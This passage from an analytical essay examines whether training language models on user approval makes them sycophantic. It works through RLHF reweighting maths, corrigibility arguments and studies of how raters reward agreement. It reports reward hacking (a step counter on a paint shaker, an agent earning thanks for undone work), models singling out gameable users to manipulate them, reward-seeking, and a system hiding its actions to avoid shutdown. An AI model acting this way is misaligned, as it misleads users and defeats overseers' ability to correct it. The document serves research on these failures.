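But retraining can itself cause drift. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that fine-tuning on even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and suggests that this is "a structural property of fine-tuning itself". A developer who retrains a model every day to fix its recipes could also be weakening its refusal to help with poisons each time.

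*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, argues that alignment has to continue after release, because regulations and cultural norms change and people discover new failures. It describes a training goal that mainly penalizes the model for fitting people's current preferences badly and for moving away from earlier versions that behaved well. A number λ sets the weight of the second penalty. A high λ makes the model keep its old mistakes, while a low one lets the latest users undo what earlier people taught it. Choosing λ therefore requires some judgment about which of these people were right.

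Frequent updates also make a model harder to check. Stephanie Chan warns in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same.

### The broad basin

In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano makes the bolder claim that a roughly corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible. A corrigible system helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Even if it has a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants, it can predict that the overseer would prefer it to have a better one, so it helps to improve itself. He concludes that developers don't have to get human values exactly right, as long as the system starts within a "broad basin of attraction", a range of starting points from which it will tend to move toward those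 values.

Getting into the basin may not be so hard, because some preferences are easy to predict. People want a machine to stop when they press the off button, and they don't want it to lie. Christiano's machine stops because the overseer wants it to, not because it treats the button press as a clue to some deeper goal. This is meant to avoid a problem with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Christiano agrees that under that approach, the machine and its overseer can become adversaries if the machine's model of people is slightly wrong. In a system like Christiano's, an error about the button would probably show up the first time somebody pressed it.

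Christiano calls the post "rambling" and doesn't expect it to convince everyone. He concedes that some small errors would put a system outside the basin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding pessimist about alignment, objects that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in unforeseen ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders its principles. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, so it wouldn't be a principle for the system to reconsider, though neither of them could test this in 2017.

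A more immediate problem is that developers can't directly measure whether a system is willing to accept correction. They can only reward behaviour that looks like willingness, so a system that has only learned to look willing may get the same score as one that is willing.

It is also unclear how the basin would work if the public were the overseer. Christiano's machine acts on people's short-term preferences, which include a preference not to be misled. But the café owner, who doesn't want to be lied to, also doesn't want to hear about wages this evening. The system will probably improve if it follows the first preference and helps her correct her budget, but it will learn nothing if it obliges her by following the second.

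### Rewards from the world

People's dislike of bad news might affect their feedback less if they waited to see how things turned out. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, object that today's raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert who approves of a cake recipe is guessing until someone eats the cake. Silver and Sutton want AI to learn mainly from such consequences, over months or years. A language tutor could learn from the student's exam results, and by the same logic the café owner's adviser could learn from her accounts.

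No single measurement captures what someone wants, so Silver and Sutton propose learning at two levels. At the lower level, the AI pursues a reward that combines several measurements from the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, these might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the system adjusts the combination based on how satisfied the user is. If the user was getting plenty of steps but felt miserable, the system could give steps less weight. In this way, a little human feedback could direct a lot of independent learning.

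They argue that continued learning makes AI safer in some respects. A system that never learns can't adapt to a pandemic or detect that it is upsetting people. If a system that keeps learning made too many paperclips, it could detect signs of human concern and change its reward long before it used up the Earth. They compare this to people setting each other targets and revising them when somebody exploits a loophole, and admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

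This is probably the most attractive of the optimistic proposals, because a real outcome such as bankruptcy is much harder to mistake for success than a thumbs-up is. But the measurements Silver and Sutton list as possible rewards include likes, visits and profit. XiaoIce's long conversations were also real events, yet Microsoft could learn very little from them about whether anyone with a stomach ache had got the right advice.

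Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align AI of this kind, replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). A computer calculates the reward from measurements, and Byrnes lists ways an AI could raise it without helping anybody. If the reward depends on step counts, the AI could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, and if it depends on signs of happiness, the AI could force people to produce them. Byrnes calls the range of possible combinations of measurements a "100-dimensional snake pit", and adjusting the combination won't help if every combination is dangerous.

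Silver said on a podcast that human distress would make such a system change course, though he added that he did not have all the answers. Byrnes replies that distress is one more measurement the system could manipulate. When a system behaves badly today, developers switch it off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for a while, then fail catastrophically once a system can plan well enough to foresee being switched off and hide what it is doing.

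Most of Byrnes's argument concerns future machines that learn almost everything from rewards. Byrnes thinks we can take a current language model's kindness more or less at face value, because the model gets its habits mostly from human writing. The paint shaker is still relevant to current systems. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, an agent could earn thanks for work it hadn't done, and doing so required no long-term plan or hostility to customers.

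### Memory and a system's own aims

Seth Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that a system that remembers may also change its aims by thinking about them. AGI here means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A new belief can change how an old value applies. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without changing their mind about whether killing is bad. Similarly, an AI that is supposed to be honest and harmless towards people might conclude that AI agents are a type of person and store that conclusion, which could change its behaviour a good deal.

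Developers would like to block such conclusions and keep the useful ones, such as which folder the reports go in, but Herd doubts that they can separate the two neatly. An AI that reflects on its beliefs and values might also make them more consistent until they settle, which Herd calls "value crystallization". This could go well if, for example, an assistant noticed that its honesty conflicted with its habit of praising bad budgets, chose honesty, wrote that down, and became harder for later users who like flattery to sway. But it could also decide that kindness matters more. Herd doesn't predict which is more likely, and suspects that the result may depend on the order of events.

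Herd's evidence is mainly comparisons with people and some anecdotes about chatbots that said they were self-aware. In April 2025, Herd knew of no agent that managed its own long-term memory the way the argument requires, but thought researchers could test the idea with existing tools.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) develops the argument and gives reasons to expect such reflection. A model's goals sometimes conflict, as when the most helpful answer isn't harmless, and the model has to prioritize one. Anthropic also encourages its Claude models to reflect, hoping they will come to endorse their values as their own. If copies of a model share a memory, a conclusion one copy reaches could spread to the others.

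The post also treats deployment as a new phase of training, in which a model learns to do well at whatever job people give it. It compares this with how jobs change people. Those who bill by the hour, for example, may become less honest about their hours. Still, the post is "cautiously optimistic" that character training will improve enough to withstand a good deal of later learning. It suggests keeping what a model learns in text that people can read, and giving the model a little training in its intended character before each daily release.

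### What people's reactions have to track

All these arguments depend on people's reactions tracking their considered judgement. The reactions don't have to be very accurate, because if the café owner's thumb slips one time in ten, a few hundred ratings will outweigh the slips. But if bad news reliably annoys her, more ratings will reinforce the same wrong conclusion, and retraining every five hours only makes the system reach it sooner. An assistant that reflects on its memories will be working from a record of what pleased her. Silver and Sutton come closest to avoiding the problem, since her accounts will show a loss whether she likes it or not, but they would still use her satisfaction to decide how much weight the accounts get.

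## What training on approval selects for, in theory

If people's ratings have a consistent bias, such as a mild dislike of bad news, researchers can calculate roughly how training on those ratings will affect a model. A preference too weak for most raters to notice in themselves can come to dominate the model's behaviour. The same calculation also shows when training on ratings would make a model more honest.

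### From votes to behaviour

A model may write millions of answers during training, too many for people to score. Developers therefore ask people to compare a smaller number of answers, two at a time, and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which one they will pick. The reward model can then score any answer.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of people picking answer A over answer B depends only on how much higher A's score is:

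probability of picking A = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

If the gap is zero, people pick A half the time. If they pick A 55% of the time, the gap is the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20.

Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the old model, because a model without one could drift into strange text that happens to score well. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible compromise between score and penalty has a simple form:

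new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Dividing by Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A higher β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour and reduces the influence of the reward.

Suppose some users are sure that antibiotics cure colds. Before training, a model agrees with them 40% of the time and corrects them the rest. Raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, so it scores 0.20 more than the correction. If β is 0.5, the agreeing answer gets a weight of 0.4 × exp(0.20/0.5), or about 0.6. The correction keeps its weight of 0.6, so the trained model agrees about 50% of the time. If β is 0.1, the agreeing answer gets a weight of 0.4 × exp(0.20/0.1), or about 3.0, and the model agrees about 83% of the time.

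The raters were split 55 to 45, yet a model trained hard on their votes sides with the mistaken user five times out of six. If they had leaned just as slightly the other way, the model would have improved:

| Raters who pick the agreeing answer | Model agrees after training, β = 0.5 | Model agrees after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 45% | 31% | 8% |

### When the raters' bias reaches the model

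A real model can agree or disagree with someone in thousands of ways, each with its own score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what happens in this general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for this kind of training.

They prove that the change in how often a model agrees with a mistaken user equals a covariance divided by Z. The covariance is between agreeing and exp(reward/β), across the old model's answers. It is positive if the answers that agree tend to be the ones with large weights. Since an answer either agrees or doesn't, the result simplifies to

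change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the old rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(reward/β) for agreeing answers and corrections. For the antibiotics question with β at 0.5, the increase in agreement is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.49 − 1) / 1.20, or about 0.10, which raises the rate from 40% to 50%.

When training is gentle (β is high), only the average rewards matter. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections, and less common if they have a lower one. Despite the paper's title, this condition doesn't inherently favour flattery. The same theorem could support assimilation, given evidence that people usually reward being corrected.

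Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by adding a user's wrong belief to quiz questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, which optimizes for reward without changing the model's weights. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer sycophantic more often on questions where endorsing answers had the higher average score, and less often where correcting answers did.

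Because of the factor p × (1 − p), training shifts a model less when it already gives one answer almost every time. If the model agreed with the antibiotics users only 1% of the time, the same raters would raise this to 1.5% with β at 0.5, and to 7% with β at 0.1. If it never agreed, the rate would stay at zero, because reweighting can't produce an answer that the old model would never give.

The kind of answer with the higher average score can still become less common when training favors high scores strongly. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 19 in 20 agreeing answers score −0.2 and the twentieth is charming enough to score 1. Corrections have the higher average, and with β at 1, the share of answers that agree falls from 40% to 38%. With β at 0.1, which makes training favor high scores more strongly, that share instead rises from 40% to above 99%, and nearly all of those answers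 are the charming kind.

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that it depends on the average logarithm of the odds that raters prefer agreement, so a few lopsided votes can outweigh many close ones. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth, 99% of raters prefer the correction because it warns of something alarming. Agreement wins 54% of all votes, yet corrections have the higher average reward. This result requires people's choices to fit the Bradley-Terry model. When they don't, the theorem guarantees a gap in the same direction only if the raters' bias is larger than the model's errors.

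Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a mistake because it feels kinder, even if they know better, or because they share the mistake and think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. They didn't test this, but if they're right, learning after deployment would be more prone to sycophancy than training with paid raters. A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's question, whereas the person who presses thumbs-up on ChatGPT has nearly always written the question.

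As a remedy, they derive a penalty of β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative, to subtract from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. For the antibiotics question, the penalty is 0.20, which exactly cancels the raters' preference and leaves agreement at 40%. Among models no more sycophantic than the old one, the penalized model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the raters taught it.

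The penalty only stops sycophancy from growing, and Shapira and colleagues did not test it. Papadatos and Freedman had already found in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy. Knowing when to subtract it is harder. The developer needs software that recognizes agreement, including when a model agrees by leaving out inconvenient facts, and also has to know that the user is wrong. This is feasible when the question is whether antibiotics treat colds, but much less so when it is whether someone should leave their husband.

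### Traits that nobody chose to reward

A model can become more sycophantic even if its reward ignores agreement completely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait, also applies to training. If whether an answer shows a trait depends only on its text, the change in the trait's average level is

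change = covariance(trait, new probability / old probability)

The covariance doesn't depend on why the two go together. Anything that high-scoring answers happen to have in common will spread.

To test this, they trained a very small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. Models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. This makes sense for a model that is poor at arithmetic, because following a hint that is right half the time is much better than guessing among four options. A model that could do the arithmetic would have had less to gain from the hints.

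This experiment matters for the assimilation hypothesis because users are often right, especially about their own affairs. A model that learns facts from them may also learn to defer to them when they are wrong, for example when they think antibiotics cure colds.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a similar equation on a larger scale to predict the results of reinforcement learning. The equation used measurements, taken before training began, of how common a behaviour was and how much the reward favoured it. After fitting one constant on a single training run, the developers predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. They could also predict whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different rewards. A developer could, in principle, run this kind of check on a batch of users' ratings before training on them.

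Selection can also happen without training. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) points out that a customer gives the next job to the copy of an AI agent that completed the last one, and a platform cuts off a copy that breaks a rule. The paper models both by how often each action earns a reward in each situation. That rate depends on what the judges choose to reward, but not on who they are or why they chose it. So if an automatic scorer checks only whether a task got done, selection will favour finishing it even where people would have objected.

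### Why a well-behaved majority doesn't protect the rest

Feedback is gameable if a model can make it positive by harming or misleading the person who gives it. In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 98 approve only of good conduct, and the other 2 approve only when the model manipulates them, for example by telling them they no longer need their medication. A model that behaves well toward everyone earns an average reward of 0.98, and one that manipulates everyone earns 0.02. If these were the only options, training would favor good conduct.

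But a model that can tell users apart can instead behave well toward the 98 and manipulate the 2, which earns 1.00.

The reweighting formula applies separately to each prompt, and the prompt includes everything the model can see about the user. So if the model can distinguish the gameable users from the other 98, the majority's votes don't affect how it treats the gameable ones. Suppose the model starts out manipulating people 1% of the time, and β is 0.1. If it can't distinguish the groups, manipulation gets 0.96 less reward than good conduct on average, and training practically eliminates it. If it can, manipulation gets 1 more than good conduct with the gameable users, and its frequency with them rises from 1% to over 99%.

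Picking out a rare group is difficult. In this example, a wrong guess loses as much reward as a right one gains, so manipulation raises the expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, that requires a clue more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. One odd phrase probably wouldn't be enough, but an hour of conversation or a page of stored memories might be. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found such targeting in an experiment where 2% of the simulated users were gameable. Adding sensible users makes gameable ones rarer, so manipulation requires a stronger clue, but it doesn't change the reward for manipulating a gameable user.

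### Changing the judge instead of the answer

These calculations treat people's preferences as fixed. A system that talks to the same person every evening can also raise its score by changing what that person likes.

Suppose the café owner from earlier consults an adviser on ten evenings, and each approval earns the adviser one point. She approves of frank advice half the time, so a frank adviser earns 5 points on average. Another adviser spends the first two evenings persuading her that people who bring up staff costs are just envious. She finds this a bit odd and approves only 30% of the time. Afterwards she distrusts criticism and approves of praise 90% of the time. This adviser earns 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.9, or 7.8 points, even though her budget still leaves out wages.

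Whether training produces such a strategy depends partly on how long a period the reward covers. If a developer scores each reply on its own, training discourages the replies from the first two evenings because they score poorly, but it encourages them if the developer scores all ten evenings together.

Scoring replies separately isn't a complete defence, though. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied changes that a system causes in its own users or other inputs. For instance, a recommender system might predict clicks better if it narrowed its users' interests. They found that systems trained only for immediate reward could still start exploiting such changes when an outer loop repeatedly kept the best performers. A company that scores every reply separately, but then keeps whichever version of its chatbot has the best ratings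 after a month, is running much the same kind of outer loop.

Developers can't simply forbid influence either, because good advisers change people too. Teaching the café owner to read a cash-flow forecast would also make her more likely to approve of frank advice later, and she'd probably be glad she had learned. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues looked for a rule that separates this kind of influence from the unwanted kind. They compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when people's preferences change, such as satisfying the preferences people had before the change, or those they had after it. All eight either left room for unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. Aiming for people's considered judgement has the same problem, because a system that talks to someone for years may affect what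 they would endorse on reflection.

### Varied training and the pursuit of reward

A model can earn approval through many habits, such as praising budgets and apologizing for bugs, or through the single habit of working out what the person scoring it wants. Researchers call this single habit reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives examples of each without the other. An AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points. This was reward hacking, but the program wasn't seeking reward because it had no concept of reward. A coding model that considers cheating on its tests, but doesn't because it thinks a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking.

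Meinke also worked on Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues. It introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

Variety may be one such pressure. Training on many kinds of task should favour a strategy that works on all of them, such as seeking reward. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer trains a model with 1,000 updates. If there is only one kind of task, all 1,000 can reinforce a habit that suits it. With 100 kinds of task, only about 10 updates reinforce each specialized habit, but all 1,000 can still reinforce working out what the grader wants, provided that what the model learns about one grader carries over to the next. Deployment is about as varied as training can get, because users bring such a wide range of tasks.

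*Physics of RL* proposes the same hypothesis and explores it with a toy model. In its simulations, reward-seeking became more common as the number of environments grew, if it initially gave an advantage on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as specialized skills did. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is thinking about reward.

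However, the argument from variety gives equal support to the strategy of working out what would really help each person, since that also applies to every conversation. This strategy earns the same reward as reward-seeking when people approve of what helps them, but less when they don't.

The evidence that ordinary training produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one OpenAI model from different stages of its reinforcement learning, and taught each that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often chose what the grader preferred. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat this on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement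 learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

### Where real deployments differ

The reweighting formula describes where training would end up with unlimited data, a perfect reward model and perfect optimization. Real training falls well short of these conditions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations could alter the effect they predict.

The formula also lets a model change its behaviour on one prompt without affecting any other. Real models use the same weights for every conversation, so an update that makes a model more honest about bugs may also make it more honest about budgets, and one that reinforces flattery of a few lonely users may make it flatter everyone more. Feedback from the majority could therefore protect the minority after all, or feedback from the minority could change how the model treats everyone else.

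Developers rarely reward approval alone. If a developer also gave corrections 0.3 points for accuracy, correction would earn 0.10 points more than agreement, despite the antibiotics users' 0.20-point preference for agreement. With β at 0.1, agreement would then fall from 40% to about 20%. A fairly small accuracy bonus can reverse the drift, but only on questions where the developer has some way to check the answer.

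Deployed models also go through many rounds of training. If the penalty in each round measures distance from the previous version rather than the original, small changes add up. Five rounds with β at 0.5 raise agreement to 83%, the same as a single round at 0.1, and ten rounds raise it to 97%. The frequent retraining that Christiano favours would therefore compound any consistent bias in people's judgements.

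The raters also change during those rounds. Some of the people who prefer correction will get tired of a flattering chatbot and leave. In the antibiotics example, if a fifth of those users left, the share of votes for agreement would rise from 55% to 60%, and the reward gap would more than double.

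## What people reward when they rate AI answers

In the antibiotics example, we invented the figure of 55% for raters who picked the answer that agreed with a mistaken user. Training made the model worse because that figure was above 50%, and would have made it better if the figure had been below 50%. Since 2023, researchers have measured what real raters prefer. Most studies find some preference for answers that agree with the user, but its strength varies widely, and among some raters it disappears when the user is wrong.

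### Where the claim comes from

The usual source for the claim that ratings teach models to flatter is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They first tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found that all of them deferred to users. Replying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" was sometimes enough to make an assistant drop a correct answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions.

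To see whether ratings could be the cause, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which paid crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. The model predicted 71% of new choices correctly, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

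No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. But truthfulness also helped, and each effect is for answers that are otherwise equal. If a user believes antibiotics cure colds, an answer that agrees gains from matching that belief but loses from being false. So this analysis doesn't show that raters prefer false answers that match their beliefs to true answers that don't.

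A second experiment came closer to testing that. For each of 266 common misconceptions, crowdworkers chose between an answer that endorsed it persuasively and one that explained why it was wrong. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so when they chose the wrong answer, it was probably because it fooled them rather than because it flattered them.

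The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive falsehood higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time. Optimizing for these scores made some kinds of sycophancy more common and others less common. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy, a more modest claim than the one people often cite them for.

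### Three groups of raters

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) points out that users are often right, so agreement alone isn't evidence of sycophancy. Its AI grader therefore judges whether the user's claim is valid before placing the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement. In two checks, the grader matched people's verdicts 92% and 93% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate.

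They graded 41,783 cases from three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF, which Sharma and colleagues had also used, comes from paid crowdworkers who acted as users. Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can ask a question, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Community Alignment, designed to capture diverse values, comes from annotators in five countries.

The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

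| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

If each tie counts as half a vote for each side, the more agreeable answer got 55% of the votes in HH-RLHF, 54% in Chatbot Arena and 51% in Community Alignment. The invented figure of 55% was close to these. But these totals include many votes for answers that agreed with someone who was right, as a good adviser would.

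The last row matters more for the corruption hypothesis. When a user insists on something like "it's fine to read a partner's private messages", the gap in Chatbot Arena corresponds to the more agreeable answer getting 62% of votes, compared with 49% in Community Alignment. Under the earlier reweighting formula, a model that starts by agreeing 40% of the time and trains hard (β at 0.1) would end up agreeing 99% of the time with the public's votes from Chatbot Arena and 30% with the annotators' from Community Alignment. This is a rough estimate, because the more agreeable of two answers may still challenge the user, but it shows how much could depend on the choice of raters.

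Bhattacharjee and colleagues suspect that the raters understood their task differently. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may pick the answer they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may be thinking about values. Arena voters also judge replies to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that this would produce more sycophancy, and the Arena figure is consistent with that. But the three collections also differ in what people asked and in the answers they saw, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

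In Chatbot Arena, the gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points in low-stakes conversations to 16.3 in high-stakes ones, but among the crowdworkers it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people with a serious problem want reassurance, while people who are only pretending to have one become more careful. In all three collections combined, users who seemed closed to disagreement preferred validation more strongly.

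Even when people vote for answers that agree with a user who is right, those votes might teach a model to agree with users in general, much as Soubki and colleagues' small models learned to follow hints. The Meta researchers raise this possibility, but they examined the votes without training a model on them.

### When the rater is another model

Developers also have AI models rate answers by following written instructions. This lets developers change the question while keeping the rater the same, which is difficult with people.

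Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write marking instructions for each value without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also prepared instructions that favoured the opposite of each value. They then trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the scores a judge gave under each set of instructions.

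After 1,000 updates, the models trained for these values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% for the models trained for the opposite values and 37.9% for a model with a neutral judge. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points. These effects are small, and smaller than the effect of showing a model a profile of the user, which the team also tested. But the average gap nearly doubled over the last 500 updates, so longer training might have widened it further. With 20 values picked at random, the gap went in both directions. Training a model to be supportive also requires someone to decide whether supporting the café owner includes telling her about the wages.

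AI raters also complicate the best-known attempt to show that human preferences are not to blame for sycophancy. If ratings were the main source of sycophancy, a model should be much less sycophantic before its developers train it on them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tests this on OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three small models whose developers published copies from each stage of training. After pre-training and fine-tuning on example answers, these models go through a preference stage, where they learn from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

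The researchers ran three tests on each model, checking whether it abandoned correct answers when a user objected, echoed users' opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and flattered people who asked for personal advice. Of the nine scores, the preference stage raised four, by 4.2 points on average, lowered four and left one unchanged. Before that stage, every score was already at least 92% of what it was afterwards. Fine-tuning on example answers generally raised the personal-advice score the most, taking Tülu 3 from 48% to 75%.

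However, people supplied hardly any of the preferences used to train these models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes where the preferences came from. For nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the "better" answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the "worse" one. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the better answer. Tülu 3's pairs also came from a process that used a GPT model as a judge. So in at least two of the three models, the preference stage provides almost no evidence of what people reward.

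People's ratings may instead have had an earlier influence, through the fine-tuning text. Much of that text came from commercial models that had already been trained on preferences, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. They also measured how strongly a Stanford collection of real human preferences activated an internal pattern associated with agreeing. It scored lower than both the example answers and the AI-made pairs. This test was preliminary, but it is the part of their study that bears most directly on human raters. The rest of the study shows that a model can become sycophantic before anyone rates its answers, but not how ratings would then affect it.

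Blank and colleagues also found a much bigger effect from OLMo 3's preference stage. The model gave up correct answers under pressure 12% of the time before the stage and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues found that a similar behaviour rose from 60% to 64%. Their simulated users argued harder, moving on to justifications and citations, so the rate may have had less room to rise.

Nothing in OLMo 3's preference data openly rewarded giving in to users. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the correction was reasonable. But Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and OLMo 3 apparently learned to give in from pairs of their answers on other subjects. When the researchers trained on the Qwen pairs with the labels reversed, the rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Chatbot Arena voters also usually compare two different models. If they prefer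 the smarter model for good reasons, they might still pass its tendency to give in to a model trained on their votes, even if they don't like flattery.

### Advice about a quarrel

Votes in a dataset don't measure how an answer affected its reader. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complained that none of the methods they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophantic answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) have since measured this in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

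In the first two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the poster in a quarrel taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

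People who got the flattering replies were less willing to apologize, improve the situation or change their own behaviour than people who got disapproving ones. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined quarrels and 10% lower in the real ones. They were also more convinced that they were right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

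Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they said they were 13% more likely to use the AI again for similar questions. People rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI and not a human, but the reply influenced them just as much.

Participants may not have known that they were rewarding flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint that people called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. Someone who wants an honest opinion and believes they got one has good reason to rate it highly, but they might want to change that rating if they later learned that the chatbot had been instructed to take their side.

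The live experiment compared approval only with disapproval, which seriously limits what it can show about what people reward. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody had established who was at fault in these real conflicts, so the second chatbot presumably condemned some people who had behaved quite well. A reply such as "I see why you were angry, but you should still call her" would fit neither description. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants often took neutral replies for approval.

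The disapproving chatbot did surprisingly well under these conditions. The flattering chatbot's quality rating was 0.46 points, or 9%, higher, which implies that the disapproving one averaged about 5 out of 7, even after telling people for eight rounds that they had behaved badly. A chatbot that was frank but kinder might have closed the gap, or even beaten the flattering one.

The experiments show that flattery affects what people intend to do and how they rate the adviser. But participants gave their ratings right after the conversation, before they had seen the other person again, so the experiments can't show how many would later have wished for different advice.

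### Approval before and after acting on advice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on that from 1.5 million conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI classifiers to look for conversations that could weaken a person's own judgement, such as those in which Claude confirms a false belief, delivers moral verdicts on the user's partner, or writes every message the user sends in a courtship.

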